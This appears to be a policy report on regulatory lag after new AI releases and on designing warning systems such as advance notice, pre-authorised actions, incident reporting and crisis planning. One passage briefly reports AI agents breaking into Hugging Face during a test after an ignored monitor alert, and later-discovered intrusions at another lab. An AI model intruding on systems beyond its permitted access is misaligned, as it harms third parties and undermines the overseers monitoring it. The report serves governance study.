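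Both can be right if the time available also shrank. China's generative AI measures came 258 days after ChatGPT, a lag that would have been well within the 30 months between GPT-3 and its wide use. After Mythos, an open-weight model of equal capability was available within 211 days, so a government that acted as quickly as China did in 2023 would have been at least 47 days late.

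## Why do some institutions respond faster, and is faster better?

Institutions have acted fastest when they already had the legal power to act and a company had told them about the problem. Speed matters most when delay would let harm grow or become irreversible. Otherwise, waiting for better evidence can lead to a better rule at a lower cost.

No study has isolated what makes some institutions respond faster. There are few cases, and the likely causes tend to occur together. The most useful evidence comes from comparing responses that were alike in most ways but differed in speed.

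### Legal powers already in place

According to the six-milestone analysis, the most consistent predictor of a quick response is the use of existing law. Three orders that needed no new law fit this explanation. Italy's order against ChatGPT took 120 days, Australia's order against DeepSeek took 15, and the American export-control order took 3.

Italy's data protection authority responded faster than the others in the EU, although all of them had much the same powers under the GDPR. Existing powers make a fast response possible, but officials still have to decide to use them. *Governing rapid technological change* makes a similar point about the culture and competence of enforcers, and cites regulators' inaction over ChatGPT's GDPR compliance as an example.

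### Public attention

The same author also examined whether news coverage and public interest lead to regulation, using worldwide news articles, Google searches and a hand-coded list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. AI regulatory events rose from an average of 0.15 per month before ChatGPT's launch to 1.00 per month afterwards, or from roughly 14 events in almost eight years to 37 in about three.

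The rise coincided with the largest spike in searches and the most positive sustained coverage of AI in the data, so alarming news can't be the only thing that prompts regulation. The amount of coverage didn't help predict regulation once searches were taken into account. Searches predicted more positive coverage (p = 0.006), but coverage didn't predict searches (p = 0.905). The p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if the two were unrelated.

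The tests were inconclusive about whether public attention leads to regulation or whether laws, news and new capabilities were all growing together. The EU and China were already preparing AI rules before November 2022, so a before-and-after comparison would probably have shown a rise even without ChatGPT. Recent events are also easier to find than those from 2015, so a hand-coded list could exaggerate the increase.

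Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether changes in how the public discussed AI came before similar changes in what US federal policymakers said. The public led policymakers' attention to AI in general, but only when it discussed the economic side of AI. It had no special role in drawing attention to ethical problems.

*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) argues that a sense of crisis after the generative AI releases of late 2022 and early 2023 changed the British government's approach. But the government continued to rely largely on voluntary commitments. Public attention probably makes officials recognise a capability sooner, but the evidence that it speeds up binding rules is weak.

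### Advance notice and technical staff

Advance notice best explains why the first American response to Claude Mythos Preview was fast, since Anthropic had briefed officials before those officials met the bank chiefs. But advance notice didn't speed up everything. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, Anthropic had also been consulting CISA before the launch, yet CISA got full access to the model only two months later.

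The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is a rare case of one institution getting access to two models at very different speeds. It had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 at about the same time, five months after the Mythos announcement and more than three months after Anthropic agreed in principle to give access.

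The developer's willingness probably explains part of the difference, but the two cases also differed in other ways. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that some of the delay came from arranging secure access on the European side. That work may have made the second case easier. Astra was also a released product, while Anthropic restricted Mythos.

The AI Act's enforcement powers may also have helped. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesperson had said the EU would ensure it had access to Mythos, if needed, once those powers began in August. ENISA was testing the model less than six weeks after the powers began. The Commission hasn't said whether pressure on Anthropic led to that access.

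Britain's AI Security Institute could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models because its technical staff had been building harder hacking tests since 2023. Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In the 32-step simulated attack, it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the institute couldn't tell whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system.

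The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that, according to a British minister, the government had already acted on the institute's findings. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was still talking to Anthropic and had no access for testing. Britain had both skilled staff and access to the model, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. The two may be connected, since a developer has more reason to share a model with people who can test it.

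### Rivalry and changes of government

Competition between countries seems to speed up some responses and slow others. The six-milestone analysis suggests that it sped up some European and Chinese rules, but slowed American ones because the Trump administration made American dominance in AI a priority. Governments restricted DeepSeek's app within weeks, whereas President Trump postponed his 2026 order on AI security over concerns about innovation. Rivalry may therefore speed up restrictions on foreign products and delay those on a country's own developers. But concern about confidential data could explain the DeepSeek bans just as well.

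The clearest effect of a change of government came when Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on his first day back in office. AI policy in the United States at first appeared bipartisan, and *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) examines how it became partisan. If it remains partisan, new governments may undo more of their predecessors' work. Still, Trump's administration revoked one order and later signed another on new models with no change of government in between. So far, elections have more clearly affected how long responses last than how soon they come.

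### Long neglect, then sudden action

In a 1993 book, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out a general theory of why policy changes in bursts, called punctuated equilibrium. They observe that most issues usually develop routinely, but that dramatic changes also occur regularly in American politics.

Jones and Baumgartner (2005) attribute this pattern to "disproportionate information processing". Officials can deal with only a few problems at once, so they give some signals too much weight and ignore others. The neglected problems keep growing. When an event forces one onto the agenda, officials have to make up for the neglect, often with one large change.

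Institutional friction makes the bursts larger. Friction is the effort of turning concern into a decision, for example through votes, consultations and negotiations. Suppose pressure for new rules grows by one unit a month. A regulator that can act at two units will make a small change every two months. A parliament that needs 24 units will do nothing for two years and then make a change twelve times as large. *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (True, Jones and Baumgartner) compares data from different stages of policymaking and attributes most of the pattern to friction.

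Friction would explain why officials responded to new AI models with letters and meetings within days but needed years to pass laws. It would also explain why institutions responded slowly to the gradual improvement of agentic coding.

Researchers normally test the theory by comparing the sizes of many policy changes. It predicts more tiny changes and more huge ones than a bell curve would. There are too few AI rules for such a test. Some political scientists also prefer "thermostatic" models, in which policymakers respond more proportionately to events.

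The evidence on AI is mixed. The jump in regulatory events after ChatGPT looks like a burst, but *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), a statistical study of AI innovation and public response, found no clear break at the launch. For each month of 2022, the study tested whether separate models of the 12 months before and after it fitted the data better than a single model of all 24. Four of the months contained a milestone, such as the release of Stable Diffusion or ChatGPT. February, which had no milestone, ranked first for improvement in fit, and the month of ChatGPT's launch ranked eleventh out of twelve. However, the method could easily miss a gradual response, and the overall shift in the relationship between innovation and response was largest around ChatGPT's launch.

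Narratives about AI in the European Parliament stayed very stable from 2020 to 2024, and ChatGPT had little effect on them, according to a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer reported in CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed AI* (2026). Parliament still added duties for general-purpose models in those years, so a legislature can change a law substantially without its members changing how they talk about the subject.

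The theory describes the gap between quick reactions and slow lawmaking well, but it doesn't predict how long an institution will ignore a capability or which event will make it act.

### The case for waiting

A large change after long neglect can be bad, especially if officials still know little about the problem. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that governments should often let the gap between technology and law widen instead of rushing to close it.

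Rinehart borrows from finance the idea of a real option, which is a company's right, but not obligation, to make an investment later. The option is valuable because the company can see how the market develops before committing money. Regulators have a similar option, since they can pass a rule now or wait until they know more. Passing the rule uses up that option, so the rule's benefits should exceed its costs by enough to make up for the lost flexibility.

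Waiting to pass a new law doesn't leave AI ungoverned. Rinehart counts more than 500 US federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, in addition to court cases and powers such as product recalls. Companies may still want a new law to reduce their legal uncertainty, but Rinehart thinks a rushed and badly designed one could leave everyone worse off.

The argument depends on rules being hard to reverse, and *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) explains why they often are. Companies reorganise around a new statute, and some people come to depend on the work of complying with it, so the statute has defenders even if it was a mistake. A mistaken rule in a large market can also spread to other jurisdictions. California's flammability rule for furniture effectively became a national standard, and people understood the health harms of the flame retardants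 only later.

AI rules can become outdated especially quickly. Dickinson and Frazier give the example of thresholds based on computing power, which lawmakers intended for only the very largest models but which many more models have passed or soon will. They would rather rely on courts, which can apply established principles of negligence and product liability to new facts. If legislators do act, Dickinson and Frazier recommend three safeguards:

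- a sunset clause, under which the law expires unless evidence justifies renewing it
- a sunrise clause, which delays the law until the authorities are able to enforce it
- a compulsory review of whether the law worked

They accept that courts can be slow, but consider that better than making a mistake permanent.

Some AI rules have been less permanent than this suggests. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties before they began. But an executive order is much easier to revoke than a statute, and the EU needed 250 days to pass the amendments that included the postponement. The argument's reliance on courts is a greater weakness. Courts mostly act after someone has suffered harm, which is too late if money can't compensate for it.

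### When waiting fails

An invented example shows how waiting can save money and when it stops doing so. Suppose a new AI ability is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If it is dangerous, it will cause $100 million of damage, including $10 million in the first year, unless a rule prevents it. The rule costs $40 million, which nobody can recover later. After one year, experience will reveal whether the ability is dangerous.

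| Choice | Cost if dangerous ($ million) | Cost if harmless ($ million) | Average ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pass the rule | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Pass it now | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 10 + 40 = 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Wait, but $50 million of damage occurs in the first year | 50 + 40 = 90 | 0 | 45 |
| Wait, but the damage can't be prevented after a year | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Passing the rule now is better than never passing it, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend it. Waiting is better still in the third row, because the government avoids spending $40 million on a harmless ability. Waiting loses this advantage if the harm grows quickly or becomes irreversible in the meantime.

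Let K be the cost of the rule, p the probability that the ability is dangerous and h the damage during the wait if it is. As long as the rule would still be worth passing afterwards, waiting is better if

p(h + K) < K, or h < K(1 − p)/p

If the probability of danger is 50%, waiting is better when the damage during that year is below $40 million. If the probability is 80%, the damage must be below $10 million.

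Waiting also helps only if the government learns something from it. If it knew no more after a year and passed the rule anyway, it would pay $40 million plus an average of $5 million in damage, which is worse than acting at once.

The case for waiting is weaker when a rule is easy to reverse. If repealing the rule after a year recovered three-quarters of its cost whenever the ability proved harmless, acting now would cost $10 million in that case and $40 million otherwise. The average would be $25 million, the same as waiting. The sunset clauses that Dickinson and Frazier recommend therefore also make early action less risky.

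Economists have studied the same problem in environmental policy. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) compared adopting a $2 billion pollution policy immediately with deciding ten years later. Adopting it immediately had a net benefit of $0.5 billion, but waiting to decide was worth $0.087 billion more. When the pollutant disappeared at 1% a year instead of 2%, acting immediately was better by $0.162 billion.

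Pindyck also found that greater uncertainty can strengthen the case for waiting. When he widened the range of possible damage but kept the average the same, the advantage of waiting rose from $0.087 billion to $0.506 billion. Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor argument for acting early. Evidence that a catastrophe is possible is different, because it usually raises the average as well.

*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) states that in climate policy, waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast-approaching tipping points favour early action.

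The case for waiting is fairly strong for AI's effects on employment, which develop slowly. It is much weaker for hacking, because open-weight models matched Mythos Preview well within the year a government might need to gather evidence.

The comparison with finance also fails here. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when companies should adopt AI, cites earlier work showing that a real option requires a credible right to act later and a limited loss in the meantime. A regulator has neither if people can download a dangerous model and the damage it could do has no clear limit.

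### Preparing or slowing down

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also notes that a company can gain experience of its own by running a small trial, but not by waiting. The same is true of governments. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build the staff, information sources and flexible powers they would need later. This keeps most of the benefit of waiting and shortens the eventual response. Much of the cost would fall on taxpayers instead of AI companies, although some of the proposals, such as mandatory testing, could burden companies more than the "negligible" amount that Winter and Bullock expect.

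A government could also slow the technology itself. The government Rinehart describes waits while companies continue to release new models. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) instead models a regulator that limits how fast a company can expand the use of a technology. In the model, people learn about the technology's dangers by using it more widely and by letting time pass, since some side effects take time to appear. Wider use can't be undone in the model, but delay postpones the benefits.

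Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a limit that changes as evidence arrives gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. The regulator also has no reason to abandon such a limit later. The proof assumes the regulator can observe and enforce the limit, which is plausible for a service on a company's own servers but not for a model that anyone can copy.

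### What European experts expected

*Governing rapid technological change* surveyed 29 European specialists in two rounds in mid-2024. Of those who answered the question in the first round, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation. Almost all of the rest were neutral. 86% of respondents considered this outcome undesirable.

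The experts did not conclude that laws should simply come sooner. One pointed out that the AI Act took years to draft and that many people still thought it was rushed. When the researchers asked what would keep European regulation up to date, 84% rated sufficient resources for enforcement as important, the highest score of any option. Updating the rules through secondary legislation followed at 78%, and a technology-neutral definition of AI scored 61%.

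These figures show what a small group believed before agents or Mythos Preview appeared. The researchers invited 203 people, and only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry. But the experts' emphasis on enforcement is consistent with the later cases, where a lack of staff and access to models limited what agencies could do.

### Fast and adequate

A short lag doesn't show that an institution's response helped. There is no agreed standard for an adequate response to AI, and most international indices count laws, strategies or agencies. A better test would be whether the people who could reduce a harm changed what they did, and whether the harm then fell.

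We can't apply this test to the American bank meeting on Mythos, because the meeting left no public evidence of its effects. The commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the bank chiefs left without being told what duties the warning created. It proposes that agencies send participants a confidential written summary and require each bank's risk committee to document its response. This would take little extra time, and supervisors could then check whether the warning had any effect.

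Responding quickly can also mean having to redo the work. After a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the US Transportation Security Administration issued emergency directives on pipeline security. According to the same commentary, the directives lacked procedural detail, and the agency had to revise them over the next two years. They may still have been better than having no rules during that time, so the revisions don't prove that the agency should have waited.

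ENISA got access to GPT-6 Astra within a week, which was fast by the standard of these cases. Its access to Mythos was less complete. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that the agency received Mythos 5 but not the newer version 5.1. The Next Web points out that it is unclear what would happen if ENISA's tests of either model revealed a serious problem.

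## What would a warning system need in order to give enough time?

A warning gives enough time only if the institution that has to act on it can finish responding before the capability is in wide use. Suppose an agency needs 14 months to bring a rule into force, and open-weight models match the best closed model six months after its release. The warning must then come at least eight months before the closed model is released. If it comes later, the agency has to work faster or somebody has to delay the open-weight model.

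The same calculation works for any institution. If L is the institution's total lag, counted from the alarm, and g is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matches it, the alarm has to come L − g before the closed model's release. The table applies this formula to lags from earlier cases, with g set at six months (183 days).

| Response | Total lag in days | Latest useful alarm |
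|---|---|---|
| US executive order after Mythos | 56 | 127 days after release |
| US review framework after Mythos | 118 | 65 days after release |
| China's generative AI measures | 258 | 75 days before release |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | 604 | 421 days before release |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 976 | 793 days before release |

For the last row, the warning would have to come more than two years before release, when the lab has probably not started training the model.

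Even these figures are optimistic. The lowest estimate of the gap for hacking is about four months, which means the agency in the example would need its alarm ten months ahead. Even then, if 14 months is its median lag, it will be late about half the time. Defences also take time to work, so if computer owners need two months to install repairs, the alarm has to come two months earlier. Three of the five lags began with ChatGPT, which officials could try for themselves, and they may respond more slowly to a prediction.

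*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) measures warning time from when a lab tells the government about a dangerous capability to when that capability reaches malicious or irresponsible actors. Governments could try to slow that spread, but *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that restricting capabilities becomes less feasible and less effective over time. If so, governments will depend more and more on acting quickly and preparing in advance.

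### How public health measures its delays

AI policy has no agreed target for these delays, but public health does. In 2021 Frieden and colleagues proposed the 7-1-7 target, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*. The target is for health services to detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one day of detection, and complete the early response within seven days of notification. The World Health Organization included the target in its programme of work published in 2025.

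The target has a fixed definition for each date. For a disease that is not normally present, an outbreak emerges when the first known patient develops symptoms. For one that is always present, it emerges when cases rise above the usual level by a preset amount. An outbreak is detected when it is first recorded in any system. The response is complete only when health services have carried out every applicable item on a list of seven, including starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory and setting up coordination. An AI version could define emergence as the first time a model passes a fixed test during training, so that nobody could choose the starting date afterwards.

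*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics* (Mom, Seng and colleagues, 2026) studied Cambodia, which adopted the target in 2023.

| | Five countries, 2018–2022 | Cambodia, January 2023–July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
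| Events | 41 | 58 |
| Detected within 7 days | 54% | 62% |
| Notified within 1 day | 71% | 88% |
| Early response complete within 7 days | 49% | 86% |
| Met all three targets | 27% | 48% |

Cambodia's better results don't show that adopting the target made its responses faster. Neither study compared a country before and after adoption, the mix of diseases differed, and officials in the five countries chose which events to review.

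In the five countries, health services typically began responding on the day of notification, but took a median of eight days to complete all the early response actions. Governments have followed the same pattern with AI over a longer period, holding meetings early but making rules late. Health services also responded faster to more frightening diseases, completing the early response to viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, in a median of three days, compared with 31 days for vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles.

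Measuring each stage separately is useful because the causes of delay differ. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease, while the most common obstacle to response was difficulty getting resources quickly. Training would help with the first problem but not the second. Bochner and colleagues cite a study from Nigeria in which a revolving fund for outbreak investigations led to faster responses.

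### Medicines and older technologies

The record for dangerous medicines is less encouraging. In *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015) examined 95 drugs that regulators or manufacturers had withdrawn because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 left the market within a year of the first reported death, 12 in the second year and 38 later. Reports of deaths appeared sooner for more recently launched drugs, but the time from the first reported death to withdrawal did not improve in 60 years.

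A larger study by the same researchers, *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016), covered medicines withdrawn because of any adverse reaction. The median time from the first report of harm to the first withdrawal was six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. When harm was reported sooner, action did not follow any faster.

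Some of the apparent improvement in detection probably comes from the study's end date. A drug launched in 2000 could enter a study that ended in 2013 only if doctors reported the harm and the drug was withdrawn within 13 years, so recent drugs will seem to move quickly through every stage. That bias should also have shortened the time from report to withdrawal, which makes the lack of improvement there more striking.

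A long wait was not always a mistake, because a first report is often weak evidence. For 71% of the 462 medicines, the best evidence before withdrawal came from case reports, which describe what happened to individual patients. Regulators have also changed their minds, as when Sweden withdrew the painkiller metamizole in 1974, allowed it again in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999.

Institutions took much longer to respond to older technologies. The United States began federal regulation of aviation 23 years after the first powered flight and created a dedicated agency after 55 years. It established the Federal Communications Commission 58 years after the first telephone patent. Nuclear power, which began as a government project, came under regulation within four years but had no independent safety regulator for 33.

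These counts start when almost nobody could use the invention yet, so they aren't comparable with lags counted from ChatGPT's launch. Few Americans had flown by 1926, when the first federal aviation law passed, and the industry had lobbied for the law because it believed flying needed safety standards to succeed commercially. A lag of 23 years could therefore leave a better margin than Italy's 120 days did.

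### When nobody acts on the warning

The drug studies fit a problem that scholars of international conflict had already described. George and Holl (1997), in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, argued that efforts to prevent conflicts often fail because governments don't respond to warnings they have received. Taking a warning seriously can oblige leaders to spend money and political support on a danger that may never arise. Researchers have since become much better at forecasting conflicts, but still complain that decision makers make little use of the forecasts.

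AI companies and governments have had the same trouble. An OpenAI security tool raised an alert 14 days before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and on-call staff let the test continue. CISA had a briefing on Mythos by mid-April 2026 but no full access to the model until June. A more sensitive detector would not have helped in either case.

An earlier warning helps only if someone starts work in response. Proposals for better warning should therefore be judged on which part of the lag they shorten and on the consequences of a false alarm.

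### Earlier signals from tests and forecasts

Tests of unfinished models and forecasts of progress can give warning before a model is released. They shorten the time institutions take to recognize a jump in capability, but not the time they take to respond. The agency that needs eight months' notice would probably have to rely on a forecast, since the finished model might not exist that early.

Forecasts are not yet accurate enough to give this much warning. Suppose the agency had relied on the trend in hacking scores, which pointed to a model like Mythos Preview around November 2026. It would then have expected an open-weight equal around May 2027 and, needing 14 months to prepare, started work in March 2026. But Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026, so an open-weight equal was due in October, seven months before the agency would have finished.

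Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, without relying on a single predicted date. Officials would reassess their plans after observable events, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project on its own or AI automating more than half of AI research. If very powerful systems arrive in the late 2020s, annual assessments would be too slow. Tests also need constant replacement, because models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years.

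They would also base security measures on what models can do, but let measures for workers wait for observed effects on jobs. This is sensible because hacking ability spreads much faster than firms reorganise.

A false alarm wastes little if it leads only to a reassessment, which takes some experts' time. It wastes more if a government hires people and writes rules for an ability that arrives years later than expected, though some of that preparation would probably be useful for other problems.

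### Notice to governments before release

The voluntary 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 gives warning at most a month earlier, so the agency with a 14-month lag would still be seven months short. Such short notice mainly helps institutions that can act within days or weeks. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's early briefings on Mythos Preview, which let officials warn the banks on the day of the announcement.

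Institutions would have more time if notice began when a lab first used a model internally. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview 42 days before the announcement, and OpenAI's GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. In the example, 218 days' notice would have covered most of the eight months.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a warning system for models that labs use internally. Labs would report dangerous abilities, signs of autonomy and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass the reports to groups of defenders in each field. The design borrows from banking rules introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, which are designed to detect risks building up across many banks at once. Several AI labs could likewise develop the same dangerous ability at about the same time. Mehta also wants participants to agree beforehand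 on ways to stop a crisis from spreading, because finding a risk does not ensure that anyone acts on it. The system is still a proposal, with a plan to test it in exercises.

If the government wrongly judges a model dangerous, defenders may wait up to 30 days for a useful tool. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centres check the assessments, and accepts that this would take extra time and resources. Fitting the check within the 30 days would leave the agencies less time for their own tests, while doing it afterwards would make defenders wait longer.

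*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) prioritizes assessment before deployment where harm could be urgent, widespread and hard to reverse. By that standard, advance notice matters most for powerful open-weight models, which the American framework does not cover.

### Actions authorised in advance

A government can also do much of the slow work before any alarm. It could agree that if a model reaches a certain score on a hacking test, a named agency will restrict access to it or order repairs to vulnerable systems. If drafting and consultation take up nine of the agency's 14 months, doing them beforehand cuts the response lag to five. With a six-month gap, the agency could then finish in time even if the alarm sounded a month after the closed model's release.

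Indirect but fairly good evidence suggests that institutions respond faster when powers and money are in place before a warning. The fastest binding orders on AI all used powers that officials already had, and the Nigerian fund sped up responses by having money ready. The labs' safety frameworks are a partial precedent for planning responses in advance, but Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that these frameworks trigger action only by the labs. The thresholds also differ between companies, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

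Unclear thresholds can stop people from acting together. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know the threshold, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

False alarms do more harm when an alarm triggers action with little further debate. Suppose one new model in 20 has a dangerous ability, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. Among 200 models, it would flag nine of the ten dangerous ones and 19 of the 190 harmless ones, so only about a third of its 28 alarms would be real. If every alarm delayed a release by 30 days, the developers of harmless models would lose 570 days in total.

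Suppose testers then give the 28 flagged models a second test with the same error rates. If its errors are independent of the first test's, about eight real alarms and two false ones remain. The first alarm should therefore trigger a small step, such as more testing or a private briefing, and restrictions should wait until the second test confirms it. The second test takes time, however, and misses roughly one more dangerous model.

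Even brief restrictions can be disruptive. The export-control order on Claude Fable 5 led Anthropic to withdraw the model from every customer for 19 days. Mengesha warns that repeated false alarms damage a warning system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, while failures to warn let harm build up unnoticed.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Reporting deadlines shorten the time between a company discovering an incident and the government learning of it. California's SB 53 has set such deadlines since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027.

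Notification was already one of the shorter delays in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their first incidents within a week of identifying them, but had taken months to notice the problem. In the outbreak studies, notification was also the stage that most often met its target. A deadline that starts at discovery does not speed up detection, and could discourage a company from looking. It would be more useful if companies also had to search test records regularly.

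A warning system also needs people who can act on the reports. Mengesha and colleagues observe that reporting laws are based on the assumption that a government can trace the cause of an incident, contain it and repair the damage. A false alarm mostly wastes staff time, but a small office could be overwhelmed if companies reported every minor fault to be safe. Cambodia's health service limits this problem by having local teams verify and grade each event and national teams handle the high-risk ones.

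### Planning for many kinds of crisis

In capability-based planning, a government works out what it would need to be able to do across many possible crises, instead of preparing for the most likely one. "Capability" here means something the government can do, such as stopping the use of a dangerous model, not something the model can do. Britain's experience with COVID-19 supports this method. An influenza pandemic topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government had not prepared for a disease that people could spread without symptoms.

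Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to four threats: biological attacks using AI, cyberattacks using AI, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. For each threat, they varied the scenarios along three either-or dimensions, such as whether someone intended the harm. They then asked of each government capability:

- whether it would be relevant
- whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation
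- whether anything could replace it

They also rated how much the capability would help and what harm its use might do.

The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings of each. All but one of the 13 generally needed preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once, so a single gap could make the response fail. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most priorities. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that could decisively change the outcome, mobilising institutions scored almost zero and containing deployed models came first. There are too few ratings to guide spending, and the researchers treat the rankings as illustrative.

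Planning of this kind shortens response time, especially the time officials spend working out who is in charge. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, which costs little. Since the preparations are made before any alarm, false alarms add almost nothing to their cost. The main expense is staff and equipment that may never be needed. Thresholds would also be needed to determine when to put the preparations to use.

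### Shared plans among labs

A government's plan can still fail if labs and cloud companies have incompatible plans. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, where labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would submit their planned responses to a common set of scenarios. Each would state what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it would commit. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps.

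Companies with better plans might qualify for government contracts or publicly funded computing power. A company could also deposit money that it would lose if it failed to act when the conditions it had set were met. Mengesha expects that companies will invest too little in shared preparations without such incentives, because each pays its own costs while everyone benefits.

The registry would save time organisations would otherwise spend negotiating during a crisis. So far the evidence for this comes from other fields. For example, the International Health Regulations require countries to report serious health threats within a fixed time, and nuclear authorities use a standard incident scale so they don't have to argue about terms in an emergency. The events of July 2026 suggest that AI labs could benefit too. Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure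 and found three intrusions within a day. A shared plan could have committed every major lab to start the same search immediately.

One lab's mistaken alarm could make several labs stop work at once. Financial penalties could also backfire by tempting companies to set their conditions for action so high that they would almost never have to act. The independent panel that Mengesha proposes to choose the scenarios and set the rules for auditing plans could reduce this problem if it had enough technical staff to recognise a meaningless commitment.

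### Written procedures for emergency briefings

The American bank meeting on Mythos Preview took place quickly but left no record of what the banks should do. In the commentary published by the Yale Journal on Regulation, the proposed remedy is joint guidance from the financial regulators and CISA. The guidance would describe in advance what could justify such a meeting:

- a credible assessment that a model finds or exploits software flaws far better than earlier tools
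- evidence that it has done so with software the institutions actually use
- a judgement that the usual channels are inadequate

Chief executives would have to attend in person, and the institutions would include major energy and healthcare organisations as well as banks. The agencies could publish the guidance as a joint statement, which would avoid the public consultation a formal rule requires.

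Clear procedures would mainly shorten the time between an official warning and action by the companies that receive it. They might also save officials a few days of deciding whom to invite. Nobody has tried them for AI. The precedent in the commentary is a 2021 rule on reporting cyber incidents at banks, which followed years of informal and inconsistent practice. That rule is better evidence that procedures improve consistency than that they improve speed.

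Agencies may prefer to leave no record, because lawyers can demand documents in a lawsuit and later officials may feel bound by them. The commentary counters that the banks' lawyers are already writing their own interpretations of the meeting, which the agencies can't correct. This is persuasive once a meeting has taken place, but if the prospect of a written record makes officials hesitate to call a meeting, the warning will come later.

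A false alarm would lead many boards to hold urgent reviews and might make them slower to believe the next warning. If the alarm came with a written summary, officials could at least tell every recipient which part had been wrong.
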